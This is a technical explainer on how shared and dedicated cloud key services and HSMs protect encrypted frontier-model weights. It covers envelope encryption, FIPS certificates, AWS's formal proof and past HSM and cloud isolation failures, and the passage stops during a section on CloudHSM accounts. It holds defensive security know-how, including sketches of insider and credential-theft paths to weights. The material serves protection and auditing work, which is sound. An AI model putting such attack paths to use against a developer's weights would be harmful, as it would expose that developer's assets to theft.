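# Shared cloud key services and dedicated hardware security modules for protecting frontier model weights

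## How a key service protects encrypted weights

A cloud key service holds cryptographic keys for a cloud provider's customers and uses them to encrypt or decrypt small pieces of data on request. Companies use such services to protect databases and backups, and an AI developer can use one to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The developer encrypts the weight files, leaves them in ordinary cloud storage, and keeps the key that ultimately unlocks them in the key service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each sell both multi-tenant key services, which use the same hardware for many customers, and single-tenant key services, which reserve hardware, or a division of it, for one customer.

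### Why a copy of the weights is enough

The weights of a large model are the product of the computing power, data and research used to train it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions are part of its own service, so they do not apply to the copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

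Two properties of weights help a defender. First, they are a discrete digital object that a developer can gather on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model spreads across code, documents, conversations and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Second, frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

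A thief who copies encrypted weight files can't use them without the key. But the files take up terabytes, while the key is only 32 bytes, so its theft is unlikely to be noticed in network traffic. The key therefore needs a different kind of protection than the files do.

### Two layers of keys

The usual arrangement goes by the name of envelope encryption and has two layers. A data key encrypts the weight files. A root key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the data key. (AWS calls the root key a KMS key; Google and Microsoft call it a key-encryption key.) With W for the weights, d for the data key and r for the root key, the developer stores two things:

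- the encrypted files, C = Encrypt(d, W)
- the encrypted data key, e = Encrypt(r, d)

To read the weights, someone has to undo the encryption steps in reverse order. Only the key service can do the first decryption, d = Decrypt(r, e), which is called unwrapping the data key. Any machine holding d can then recover the weights by computing W = Decrypt(d, C).

In AWS KMS, AWS's multi-tenant key service, the developer's software first calls GenerateDataKey, which returns two copies of a new data key, one unencrypted and one encrypted under the root key. The software encrypts the weights with the unencrypted copy, erases that copy, and saves the encrypted one. AWS notes that the encrypted data key can safely be stored with the encrypted weights.

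However many layers of keys a developer adds above the root key, the top one has to exist in readable form or nothing can be decrypted. The scheme keeps that top key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so the key can be used but not copied. AWS says that root keys in AWS KMS never leave its HSMs unencrypted.

In AWS's implementation, the HSM derives a fresh 256-bit key from the root key for each encryption instead of using the root key directly. It uses the derived key with AES-GCM, a standard cipher mode that also produces an authentication tag, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the ciphertext. The caller can also attach an "encryption context", a set of labels such as a model's name and checkpoint number. According to AWS's *encrypt* command reference, the caller must supply exactly the same labels at decryption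 or the request fails. This stops software from confusing one checkpoint's key with another's. The labels may appear in readable form in logs, so they can't serve as a password.

The second layer also makes root keys easier to change, because the developer can re-encrypt a few data keys under a new root key and leave terabytes of ciphertext alone. However, a stolen data key still opens the old files. The only remedy is to encrypt the weights again under a new data key, and any copy of the old ciphertext already outside the developer's control remains exposed. Scheduled rotation can also leave existing files under the old version of the root key. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, last updated in April 2026, a new version of a root key applies only to newly created resources in Google's object storage, so a checkpoint stored before the rotation stays under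 the earlier version.

### One load, from storage to accelerator

To load a 4 TB checkpoint (a saved set of weights), a machine in an inference cluster reads the encrypted files and the encrypted data key from storage. It then sends the encrypted data key and its own credentials to the key service.

Google Cloud describes the next stage for its own service. A front-end server receives the request and routes it to the right region. Common software authenticates the account and runs checks, including on its quota and any network restrictions. The key service then asks the permission system whether the caller may use the root key. If so, it fetches the encrypted root key from a database and passes it, still encrypted, to the HSM. The HSM decrypts the root key with a service wrapping key, which encrypts customers' root keys while they are outside the HSMs. It then uses the root key to decrypt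 the data key, which it returns for the reply, and the service queues a log entry.

The machine now holds the readable data key. It decrypts the files piece by piece in its own memory and copies the result into the memory of the GPUs or similar accelerators that run the model. Well-designed loading software then erases the data key.

| Stage | Root key | Data key | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files at rest | Encrypted, or inside the HSM | Encrypted, beside the files | Encrypted |
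| HSM unwraps the data key | Readable inside the HSM | Readable inside the HSM | Encrypted |
| Reply returns to the machine | Not readable outside the HSM | Readable in the provider's software, encrypted on the network | Encrypted |
| Machine decrypts the files | Not readable outside the HSM | Readable in the machine's memory | Readable in the machine's memory |
| Accelerators run the model | Not readable outside the HSM | Erased, if the software does so | Readable in accelerator memory |

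In Google's design, the customer's encrypted connection ends at the front-end server, so the data key ordinarily passes through provider software outside the HSM on its way back to the customer (third row). The HSM protects the root key throughout, but it protects the data key only until the unwrap is complete.

The weights themselves do not go through the HSM, even though it is the best-protected component in the system, partly because there is too much data. AWS KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per encryption request, so encrypting a 4 TB checkpoint would take 976,562,500 requests. Decrypting it would take as many again, and every request would need its own authentication and permission check. AWS says that data keys are meant to go to the system that handles the sensitive data so that the data need not go to the key service. Sending the weights through the HSM would also achieve very little,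 because the accelerators need decrypted numbers to compute with, and the HSM would have to return each decrypted piece to the same machine that holds the decrypted weights now.

The HSM plays no further part in loading the weights once it has released the data key. Disabling the root key afterwards will block the next load, but does not affect weights already in memory or a data key that somebody saved. Protecting weights in use requires other technology, such as confidential computing, which isolates code and data from the host machine's operating system and administrators. RAND included confidential computing in the fourth of its five security levels for model weights, and in mid-2024 judged it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. For the fifth level, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialised for machine learning, whereas the HSMs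 in today's key services guard keys.

In a variant of this path, the loading machine never contacts the key service. Cloud storage products can encrypt the files themselves under a root key that the customer controls, an option that Google and Microsoft call customer-managed keys. The storage service then unwraps the data key and decrypts the files, and applications read them just as they would under the provider's default encryption. This is convenient, but it weakens the separation between the two layers because a machine with permission to read the files gets readable weights without needing its own permission on the root key. A developer who wants to use the key service to control which machines can load a model has to encrypt the files before they reach storage, as the load traced above assumes.

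### Devices, partitions and tenants

Microsoft's *Control your data in the cloud by using Managed HSM* describes a hardware security module (HSM) as a hardened, tamper-resistant processor dedicated to cryptography, with its components covered by epoxy and a metal casing. Programs send it commands such as "decrypt this with key 7" and receive the results. Keys leave the HSM in readable form only if someone has made them exportable.

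A physical HSM can be divided into partitions, each with its own credentials, storage and keys, that software can use as if they were separate HSMs. A single-tenant service may therefore dedicate either a whole device or only a partition to a customer, and in the second case other customers' partitions can share the same hardware. In a multi-tenant service, many customers' keys pass through the same HSMs or partitions, and the provider's software and encryption keep them separate. Google offers both arrangements through one programming interface. When creating a key, the customer chooses the protection level HSM for shared hardware or HSM_SINGLE_TENANT for dedicated hardware.

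Google's SOFTWARE protection level and Azure Key Vault's Standard tier do their cryptography in ordinary software, without an HSM. For frontier weights, the relevant comparison is between shared and dedicated HSMs, and an auditor should confirm that the root key is hardware-protected.

### What a FIPS 140 level means

Providers advertise their HSMs by their level under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the current version, FIPS 140-3. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation programme. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module against requirements in eleven areas, including interfaces, authentication, firmware, physical security and self-tests, and the programme then validates the result at one of four levels.

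The levels are cumulative. Level 1 requires production-grade components and at least one approved algorithm, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec. At Level 2, the casing must show evidence of tampering, and operators must authenticate at least by role, such as administrator. Level 3, the usual level for cloud HSMs, requires the device to authenticate each operator as an individual. The device must also detect when its covers or doors are opened and respond, typically by erasing its keys. Level 4 adds multi-factor authentication and further physical defences, according to a summary by the testing company atsec (2019).

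An HSM's certificate covers only the module. NIST cautions that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and it leaves the security of the wider system to whoever operates it. In a cloud key service, that system includes the front-end servers, the permission system, the database of wrapped keys and the procedures that govern the provider's staff. The certificate is not evidence that any of these are secure, or that the customer's own settings are. If a developer's policy allows every machine in its account to unwrap the data key, a Level 3 HSM will unwrap it for any of those machines, and for an intruder with valid credentials on one of them.

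A key service's FIPS 140-3 level does not reliably indicate whether customers share the service. Microsoft lists both the shared Premium tier of Key Vault and the single-tenant Managed HSM at Level 3.

NIST scheduled validations under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Secure Controls Framework's *When do FIPS 140-2 validations expire and what happens after September 2026?* explains that the programme no longer lists a historical module as actively validated for procurement, and that whether an existing deployment may keep using it depends on the rules or contracts that bind the organisation. The change of status does not alter the device, but an auditor needs to look up the certificate itself because provider documentation can lag. Google's description from April 2026, for example, still cites FIPS 140-2 for its HSMs.

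### The decision

A developer that encrypts its weights in AWS, Google Cloud or Azure has to choose where to keep the root key. The multi-tenant options are AWS KMS, Google Cloud KMS and Azure Key Vault. The single-tenant options are AWS CloudHSM, Azure Managed HSM, Azure Cloud HSM and Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM. Dedicated hardware can change who shares the HSM, who administers it and what has to happen before it unwraps a data key. It does not protect a data key that a machine already holds, or the decrypted weights in that machine's accelerators.

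To compare how well key services isolate their customers, a developer needs to establish which components customers still share and whether a fault in one of them could expose a root key. A provider can reserve a device for one customer and still administer it, so the developer also needs to know who can create users, restore backups and replace firmware. The interface determines how much software the developer has to write and whether other cloud services can use the key directly. Key release controls determine whether the service will unwrap a data key for anyone with the right credentials, or only for a machine that can also prove what code it is running. The throughput required depends heavily on how many data keys the developer uses, since unwrapping one key per load takes far fewer requests than unwrapping a key for every file on every machine. Cost may depend on the number of requests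 or the hours for which hardware is reserved. Availability matters because no machine can start a new load without a working root key, and if the root key is permanently lost, so is every encrypted copy of the weights that depends on it.

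## How shared key services separate customers and limit operators

A developer that keeps its root key in a multi-tenant key service shares HSMs with the provider's other customers, any of whom could be an attacker. The provider's staff run the servers, replace the HSMs and install their firmware. The service has to stop both groups from using or copying the root key. It relies partly on encryption, and partly on software that checks permissions and rules that require several employees to approve a change.

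### One request through Google's shared HSMs

Google Cloud KMS sends requests for hardware-protected keys to a back end called Cloud HSM. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, last updated in October 2025, the multi-tenant version runs on clusters of HSMs that Google divides into partitions. The partitions correspond to places, such as a region, and not to customers. Each holds a regional wrapping key, which Google copies onto partitions in every HSM in the region. Any of those HSMs can then serve any customer whose keys belong to the region. (Google also sells dedicated partitions, which have a wrapping key of their own.)

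Because the HSMs use a common wrapping key, no root key depends on a particular device. If an HSM breaks, no customer loses a key, and a replacement can begin work as soon as it has the wrapping key. The common key also lets customers have far more keys than the HSMs can store. However, it is present in many devices and can decrypt the root keys of many customers.

Root keys spend most of their time in a database, under two layers of encryption. With w for the regional wrapping key and m for the Cloud KMS master key of that location, the HSM creates the root key r and encrypts it under w. Cloud KMS software then adds a layer under m. The database holds

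s = Encrypt(m, Encrypt(w, r))

When a loading machine asks Google to unwrap its encrypted data key e, the request goes through five steps:

1. Google's front end routes the request to a Cloud KMS server in the right location. The server verifies who is calling, whether that caller may decrypt with this root key, and whether the project has any quota left. A request that fails these checks never reaches an HSM.
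2. The server fetches s and removes the outer layer, which leaves Encrypt(w, r). It can't remove the inner layer, because only the HSMs hold w.
3. The server sends Encrypt(w, r) and e to Cloud HSM.
4. The HSM checks that nobody has altered the wrapped root key or its attributes. It recovers r with w, loads r into its own storage, and computes the data key, d = Decrypt(r, e).
5. The HSM returns d, and the Cloud KMS server passes it back to the caller.

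Google Cloud describes step 2 slightly differently in its general guide to Cloud KMS encryption, where the master key encrypts the wrapping key itself. An auditor who needs the exact nesting should ask Google. Under either description, r becomes readable only inside an HSM.

All multi-tenant customers in a location share m and w. Every Cloud KMS server fetches a copy of m from Keystore, Google's internal key service, when it starts and a new copy each day. The two layers prevent an engineer who copies the database from reading the root keys, and the inner layer also prevents an HSM in another region from using them. Neither layer separates one customer from another, since an HSM that holds w can unwrap every customer's root key in that region.

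Suppose that an attacker has a Google Cloud account and has stolen both the encrypted weight files and e. If the attacker asks Google to decrypt e under the attacker's own root key, the request fails because the key is wrong, and it would fail even if Google's permission software had stopped working. The attacker could instead name the developer's root key in the request. The HSM holds w and the database holds s, so the decryption would succeed if it ran. Only the permission check in step 1 prevents it. Google's list of what the HSM does includes checking the integrity of the wrapped key, but not checking which customer is asking.

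| What the attacker tries | What prevents it | Type of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reading root keys from a copy of the database | Encryption under m and w | Cryptographic |
| Using a root key on an HSM in another region | That HSM does not have w | Cryptographic |
| Decrypting e under another customer's root key | The keys differ | Cryptographic |
| Asking the service to use the developer's root key | The permission check, and the developer's policy | Software and configuration |
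| Extracting w from an HSM | The HSM's casing and firmware | Physical and software |

The failures in the last two rows would cause very different losses. Someone who got past the permission check could use the root key only through the service, because the key itself would stay in the HSM, and only until Google or the developer fixed the flaw. That limit does little to protect model weights, since one successful unwrap yields d, which can decrypt the checkpoint permanently. Someone who extracted w would threaten every customer in the region, but would also need a copy of the wrapped root keys and a way through the outer layer.

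The same separation of layers applies to Google's staff. Google says that several of its site reliability engineers, who run the service, must verify an HSM's configuration before the device enters a data centre, and that several must act together to change the configuration afterwards. The HSMs accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. Data centre technicians can't access an HSM's configuration, running state or storage. The HSMs aren't connected directly to a network. They take requests only from Cloud HSM, which takes them only from Cloud KMS. Employees with a documented reason can read a key's metadata, such as its access policy, and Google logs this access, but it says that no employee can read the key.

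Customers have to trust Google and its auditors for most of this, but they can verify some facts themselves. When an HSM generates or imports a key, it signs an attestation, which comes with certificates that trace back to both Google and the HSM's manufacturer. A developer can use the attestation and certificates to confirm that the device is a genuine HSM in its FIPS mode, that Google manages it, and that the key can't leave it in readable form. The developer can't use them to confirm that the permission check in step 1 works.

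### Domains and operators in AWS KMS

AWS KMS has a tier of customer-facing hosts and a tier of HSMs behind it. AWS says that its HSMs have no virtualisation layer to split a device among tenants, so there are no partitions to compare with Google's. AWS stores each customer's root key in encrypted form outside the HSMs. When an operation needs the key, an HSM receives the encrypted copy and decrypts it. According to AWS, the decrypted key stays in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, for the few milliseconds that the operation takes.

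AWS groups this equipment into domains. Each domain belongs to one region and consists of hosts, HSMs, operators, a set of rules and a set of secret domain keys. AWS's *Domains and domain state* explains that all the HSMs in a domain share its domain keys, which encrypt the customers' root keys. A domain key therefore serves the same purpose as w in Google's design and has an equally wide scope.

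AWS replaces the active domain key every day and re-encrypts all root keys under the new one. This limits how long a stolen domain key can be used to decrypt newer copies of the encrypted root keys. But a thief who has one day's domain key and a copy of that day's encrypted root keys could keep using those root keys afterwards, because re-encryption doesn't change the root keys themselves.

Each HSM holds the full state of its domain: the domain's name, the member HSMs and operators with their public keys, the rules for each command, and the domain keys. When the state changes, one HSM exports a signed token containing the domain keys, encrypted to each member's public key. HSMs don't communicate directly, so a host carries the token to the others, which can unpack it only if they are listed as members.

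An insider would therefore most want to alter the list of members. Suppose an AWS employee generates a key pair on a laptop and gets the public key onto the list as if it belonged to a new HSM. The next exported token would contain the domain keys encrypted to that key, and the employee could decrypt them on the laptop without attacking any real HSM.

AWS guards against this with quorum approval. AWS says every KMS operator has a hardware token, a small device holding a private key that signs the operator's commands. To add an HSM, one operator signs the command and passes it to others, who add their signatures. According to AWS's *Internal communication security*, the HSM looks up the signers' public keys in its own copy of the domain state, verifies each signature, and checks that the signers satisfy the rule for that command, for example two people from a particular role. If they do, the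 HSM exports a new state without yet adopting it. A further command tells every HSM listed in the new state to update. Changes to the operators and the rules go through the same procedure, so a single employee can't quietly lower the number of required signatures.

Customers' requests don't require a quorum, since nobody could assemble one for every decryption. Instead, each host opens an authenticated session with an HSM. The two sign and exchange temporary public keys, and the HSM issues a session key that expires after a set period. The session must also be encrypted because the HSM's replies include plaintext data keys. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the host, so a developer's data key passes through the host's software before reaching the developer, as it does through Google's software.

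AWS says that no one, including its own operators, has a way to view or export a readable root key, even during disaster recovery. The quorum rules support that claim for the HSMs, but AWS's permission system decides which customer may use which root key, under policies that the customer writes. AWS thus separates customers in the same way Google does. Each customer has its own root key, which another customer's requests can't replicate, and software determines whose requests may use it.

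### What the machine-checked proof establishes

*A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about the protocol that manages domains in AWS's design. This is a form of evidence that providers' descriptions of their own procedures can't supply. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at AWS. The proof is written in EasyCrypt, a program that checks every step of a cryptographic argument, so readers don't have to trust the reasoning line by line, though they still have to trust EasyCrypt and accept that the theorem describes the right system.

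The adversary in the theorem is a malicious insider who can put hosts and HSMs into service, remove them from service, and insert, delete or change any message between them. The insider can also create rogue identities and holds the signing keys of dishonest operators. The insider may learn some domain keys, in which case the proof concerns the secrecy of the others.

Almeida and colleagues compare the real protocol with an imaginary encryption service that is secure by construction. When a customer asks the imaginary service to encrypt a message, it instead encrypts a string of zeros of the same length and records in a private table which message belongs to the resulting ciphertext. When the customer asks for a decryption, the service looks up the message in the table. Its ciphertexts therefore reveal nothing about the messages except their length. They prove that no adversary with realistic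 computing power can tell the real protocol from the imaginary one, except with a tiny probability. An insider can still stop the system from responding, but can't learn what the domain keys protect.

The probability of breaking the protocol is smaller than

2 · ((q_ops + q_hid) · ε_sig + q_dom · ε_aead + ε_cr + ε_mrpke + ε_coll)

Here q_ops, q_hid and q_dom are upper limits on the number of operators, HSMs and domain keys. Each ε is the chance that some basic component fails:

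- ε_sig, that someone forges a digital signature
- ε_aead, that someone breaks the authenticated encryption
- ε_cr, that someone finds two inputs with the same cryptographic hash
- ε_mrpke, that someone breaks the scheme that encrypts domain keys to several HSMs at once
- ε_coll, that two signing keys coincide by accident

The bound grows only in proportion to the size of the system. With 100 operators and 900 HSMs, for instance, the formula multiplies the chance of a forged signature by 2,000. If that chance were 2⁻¹²⁸, the term would be about 2⁻¹¹⁷, which is still negligible.

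The core of the argument deals with the fake-HSM attack. A domain is honest if all its HSMs, hosts and operators are genuine and every quorum of its operators includes at least one who follows the rules. A real HSM approves a change only if a quorum of the existing operators has certified each newcomer. That quorum includes an honest operator, and honest operators certify only genuine equipment and people, so every newcomer is genuine. As a simplification, the model also has the HSM reject any change to the quorum size. The new domain is therefore honest, and the same reasoning applies to every later change. The employee with the laptop can't get onto the list without corrupting a whole quorum.

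That reasoning depends on assumptions about people that no proof assistant can check. If a quorum is two operators, two who collude or are coerced can add a fake HSM and read the domain keys. The reasoning also assumes that the first domain, which AWS sets up by hand, is honest at setup, and that honest operators can reliably recognise a genuine HSM. Almeida and colleagues state the quorum assumption explicitly and use two operators as their example. A developer worried about insiders should ask AWS what quorum sizes it uses and whether the members of a quorum report to the same manager.

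The theorem covers the protocol that encrypts and decrypts customers' root keys, but not what the rest of AWS KMS does with those keys. It therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the permission system or a policy that lets too many machines decrypt. It also focuses on honest hosts. An appendix discusses, but doesn't formalise, an extension to corrupt hosts that reveal customers' data. Under that extension, the domain keys would be safe, but a corrupt host that handled a developer's request could still read the data key in the reply.

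The program that carries out the protocol could also depart from it. The model of the protocol is 500 lines long, whereas the implementation was about 16,500 lines of Java, not counting the cryptographic libraries. AWS used integration tests to check that the two agreed. At every change to the code, it also ran an automatic check that no function could return a domain key without first encrypting it under another key. Passing this check is necessary for conformance, but a program could pass and still depart from the protocol elsewhere.

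The model also excludes physical attacks. AWS's HSMs keep their secrets in volatile memory, so the paper treats it as sufficient to guarantee that nobody can physically attack a machine without cutting its power. The proof assumes this guarantee without testing it. It also describes the 2019 protocol, so a developer who relies on the proof should have AWS confirm that the current protocol still matches.

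Within these limits, the proof gives strong grounds to think that one dishonest operator can't obtain a domain key through the protocol. The domain key is the most worrying component of a shared service because so many customers depend on it, which makes it valuable to an insider.

### Azure Key Vault Premium

Azure Key Vault's Premium tier offers HSM-protected keys, but customers can also create software-protected keys there, as in the Standard tier. A developer who pays for Premium can end up with a root key that no HSM protects, so an auditor has to check the key's type as well as the vault's tier. Keys in an HSM have the type RSA-HSM or EC-HSM, and keys in software have the type RSA or EC. Key Vault's servers have to send decryption requests for an RSA-HSM key to an HSM, but they decrypt with a plain RSA key in ordinary memory, where somebody who took control of the servers could in principle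 copy the key.

The root key in Key Vault is normally an RSA key pair. The public key encrypts, or wraps, the data key, and only the private key can unwrap it. The machine that prepares a checkpoint can therefore wrap the data key locally with a downloaded copy of the public key, and the developer can deny that machine permission to unwrap anything.

Access control works much as it does in the other two services. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, authenticates the caller, and the vault's permissions then determine which operations the caller may request. One customer's private key can't decrypt data keys that another customer has wrapped, but the service relies on software to stop one customer from using another's private key.

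To compare Premium with the other services, an auditor would need to get from Microsoft what Google and AWS publish about theirs: whether a common key encrypts many customers' root keys outside the HSMs, how many employees must approve a new HSM or a firmware change, and where an unencrypted data key goes after the HSM releases it.

### Shared services and the Level 2 claim

In May 2023, AWS announced that the HSMs in AWS KMS, its shared key service, had moved to Level 3 of FIPS 140. They had held an overall Level 2 certificate since 2017 (AWS, 2023). Comparisons of key services often state that shared services reach only Level 2 and that Level 3 requires dedicated hardware, which is no longer correct for AWS. Encryption Consulting, for example, still puts AWS KMS at FIPS 140-2 Level 2.

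Under the older certificate, the AWS KMS module was rated below Level 3 overall, although AWS says it had already reached Level 3 in four areas, including physical security and operator authentication. Customers whose regulations required Level 3 overall therefore had to use AWS CloudHSM, the company's single-tenant service. AWS now tells those customers that AWS KMS alone will meet the requirement, but the older advice to use CloudHSM remained in circulation after the reason for it was gone.

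| Shared service | Certificate | Level | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 4884 | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | Sunset date of 17 November 2026 |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | 4399 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Scheduled for the historical list after 21 September 2026 |
| Azure Key Vault Premium | Ask Microsoft for the number | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 on the newer HSMs | Which HSM platform protects the key |

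All three services therefore offer Level 3 hardware, although each entry needs careful reading. NIST's *Certificate #4884* records an interim validation, issued in November 2024 for a two-year term. The *FIPS 140 IUT entry* from sec-certs, a project that collects certification records, shows a newer version of AWS's module on the list of products under test, with a date of 25 May 2026. A place on that list means only that testing is in progress. An auditor should check NIST's current entry for 4884 to see whether a newer certificate has replaced it.

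Google's certificate covers Marvell LiquidSecurity HSMs running particular firmware versions. Because the certificate falls under the older FIPS 140-2 standard, a developer whose contract requires an active validation should ask Google which FIPS 140-3 certificate, if any, covers the devices and firmware now in use.

The Level 2 claim can still be true of an old Azure key. The Premium tier uses two generations of HSM, and Microsoft records the generation in each key version's hsmPlatform attribute. A value of 1 means the older generation, at FIPS 140-2 Level 2, and a value of 2 means the newer one, at FIPS 140-3 Level 3. A developer who finds an old version in use can create a new one and rewrap the data keys under it.

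On the AWS certificate, NIST marks "non-invasive security" and "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, which matters particularly for shared hardware. The Level 3 rating is therefore no evidence of resistance to non-invasive attacks, which infer a key from outside the device, for example from its power consumption. The certificate also gives no assurance about keys from outside the module, so a developer who imports a root key has to vouch for how it was generated.

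The certificate also does not cover the Beijing and Ningxia regions, where AWS uses different HSMs that are outside the FIPS programme and certified by a Chinese government body.

### How isolation has failed in practice

A certified HSM can still have flaws in its firmware, and researchers have found serious ones. In *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the hardware-wallet company Ledger showed that someone able to send commands to a major vendor's HSM could take complete control of it without logging in. The attacker could then read out its secrets, including keys and administrators' credentials. A separate flaw in how the HSM verified firmware signatures let the researchers install modified firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates. Some earlier flaws were in the permitted commands themselves. Almeida and colleagues cite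 a 2010 study in which Bortolozzo and three co-authors built a tool to analyse commercial security tokens, small relatives of HSMs that use the same standard interface, and found several security problems.

These results show that attackers can extract keys from such devices despite their design, but they are laboratory demonstrations, not thefts between customers of a cloud service. The same attack would also be harder to carry out from an ordinary account on a shared service, because customers can't send commands directly to the HSM. Google points out that its interface exposes much less than the HSM's own, so someone who breaks into a customer's account can't, for instance, wipe a whole device. Some inputs from customers do reach the HSM, such as ciphertext to decrypt or a key to import, and an attacker could still exploit a flaw in how the firmware handles them.

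If an attack of this type did work against a shared HSM, it could expose other customers' keys. The firmware has access to the regional wrapping key or the domain keys, which can decrypt the root keys of every customer they serve if the attacker also has a copy of the encrypted root keys. Google says it can disable the affected functions on its HSMs while the manufacturer prepares a fix. That would limit further attacks, but a wrapping key that had already been stolen would need replacing, along with the root keys it protected.

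*HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo, 2025) aims to classify publicly disclosed failures of cloud HSMs and of trusted platform modules, the security chips inside ordinary computers. It warns that a vulnerability in one tenant's HSM could expose other tenants' keys. It also says that in 2023 attackers extracted keys from a major cloud provider's HSM service through flaws in its programming interface. The paper doesn't name the provider or cite a source for this incident, which would otherwise be important evidence. For the warning about tenants, it cites a 2015 study of virtual machine placement in public clouds, which is a different problem from isolation inside an HSM.

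Their two detailed cases are much better documented, and neither involves theft of a key from an HSM. In 2019, an attacker exploited a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One to make one of its AWS servers request temporary credentials for the server's own role, then used them to read the bank's files. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo observe that the same credentials might also have worked with AWS KMS or CloudHSM, if the role had permission. An attacker with stolen credentials could take an AI developer's weights in the same way while the key service worked as designed, whether the HSM served one customer or many.

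In the 2021 case, researchers at the security company Wiz did cross the boundary between customers. They found a flaw, which they called ChaosDB, in a notebook feature that Microsoft had switched on by default for new users of its Cosmos DB database. From inside a notebook, they reached the underlying infrastructure and took certificates and access tokens meant only for Microsoft's own services. With these they could obtain the primary keys to other customers' databases, which are passwords for reading and writing data, not encryption keys in an HSM. There was no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Microsoft disabled the feature and told customers to generate new keys.

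ChaosDB shows that isolation between customers can fail in a cloud service that sits next to the key service. None of these cases shows one customer stealing another's root key through a shared HSM, though that remains possible. Neighbouring services matter for weights because a storage service can decrypt files on the customer's behalf. If a flaw like ChaosDB affected that storage service, an intruder might read the weights without obtaining the root key. Encrypting the files before upload would help against this, but moving the root key to a dedicated HSM would not.

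## What is dedicated in single-tenant services, and who administers it

In a multi-tenant key service, one wrapping key or domain key can decrypt the root keys of many customers, and the provider's software controls whose requests reach the HSM. In a single-tenant service, no such shared key can decrypt the developer's root key. However, the developer doesn't necessarily get a whole HSM, and in some products the provider's software still controls who may use the root key.

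Products sold as single-tenant differ in what the provider reserves for the customer and who administers it. The last row of the table covers developers who buy their own HSMs and ship them to Google.

| Product | Board or partition reserved | Owner of the device | Who patches firmware | Who creates users | Provider software in the request path | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | AWS doesn't say | AWS | AWS | Customer | None that can read requests, according to AWS | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, certificate 4703, active until June 2029 |
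| Azure Managed HSM | Three partitions | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's code creates the HSM accounts; the customer assigns roles to people | Yes, inside confidential enclaves | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, according to Microsoft |
| Azure Cloud HSM | Microsoft doesn't say | Microsoft | Microsoft | Customer | Ask Microsoft where the encrypted connection ends | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, according to Microsoft |
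| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Partitions on several HSMs | Google | Google | Customer's quorum registers administrators; Google's permission system covers key users | Yes | FIPS 140-2 Level 3, certificate 4399, due on the historical list after 21 September 2026 |
| Customer-owned HSM hosted by Google | Whole device | Customer | Customer | Customer | No | Depends on the model; Google requires FIPS 140-2 Level 3 or better |

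All four provider-owned products use HSMs made by Marvell, as does Google's multi-tenant service. AWS KMS uses AWS's own module. A developer who switches between the Marvell-based services changes the administrators and the surrounding software but not the HSM manufacturer, so a flaw in Marvell's firmware could affect several of these services at once.

### Whether a CloudHSM instance is a whole board

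AWS tells CloudHSM customers that they get dedicated, single-tenant access to each HSM in their cluster. It also calls these HSMs "instances", a word cloud providers use for both virtual and physical machines. Customers cannot tell from this wording whether other customers have keys on the same circuit board.

AWS cites FIPS certificate 4703 for its current instance type, hsm2m.medium. NIST's *Certificate #4703* describes the Marvell LS2, an adapter board that plugs into a server. Marvell (2026) puts the module's boundary at the outer edge of the board in its security policy for the LS2 family, the public document that defines what a laboratory tested. NIST therefore validated a whole board, but the board can hold up to 42 partitions. One of these is a master partition for managing the others, which leaves up to 41 to assign.

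A partition behaves like a separate HSM, so AWS's wording would be accurate whether each customer received a whole board or one of 41 partitions. AWS doesn't say which it provides, and an auditor should assume a partition until AWS confirms otherwise in writing.

The answer affects who could attack the root key from inside the device. Another tenant on the same board can't log in to the developer's partition, but both partitions depend on the same firmware and processor. Firmware flaws like those researchers have found in other HSMs could let that tenant into the developer's partition. The Level 3 rating that Marvell cites, like that of AWS KMS, doesn't cover non-invasive attacks, so another tenant might still infer something about a key from, for example, how long operations take.

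The master partition has only one user, the master crypto officer, who can create, delete, back up and restore the other partitions and set their default policies. If a provider owns the board, it would normally hold that account. Marvell's design prevents the provider from using this account to access the customer's keys, but allows it to delete the partition that holds them.

An auditor should also check the instance type and firmware. The older type, hsm1.medium, lost its active validation when its certificate moved to the historical list on 4 January 2026, and AWS recommends moving to hsm2m.medium. Certificate 4703 is active, and sec-certs' *Marvell LS2 HSM Family* records three validation dates after the first in June 2024, the latest in February 2026. A certificate covers only the firmware versions it lists, so the auditor needs to check the version AWS runs against NIST's current entry.

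### User accounts on AWS CloudHSM and Azure Cloud HSM

AWS advertises CloudHSM as "customer-owned, single-tenant HSM instances", but it charges for them by the hour, replaces broken ones and manages their firmware. The customer owns them only in the sense of controlling the accounts.

That control begins with a private key that the developer generates to claim a new cluster. AWS warns that anyone who can prove they hold this key counts as an owner of the cluster and the data in it. It recommends creating the key in an offline HSM and storing that HSM securely. The developer then activates the cluster by setting a password for the default administrator, according to AWS's *HSM user management with CloudHSM CLI*.

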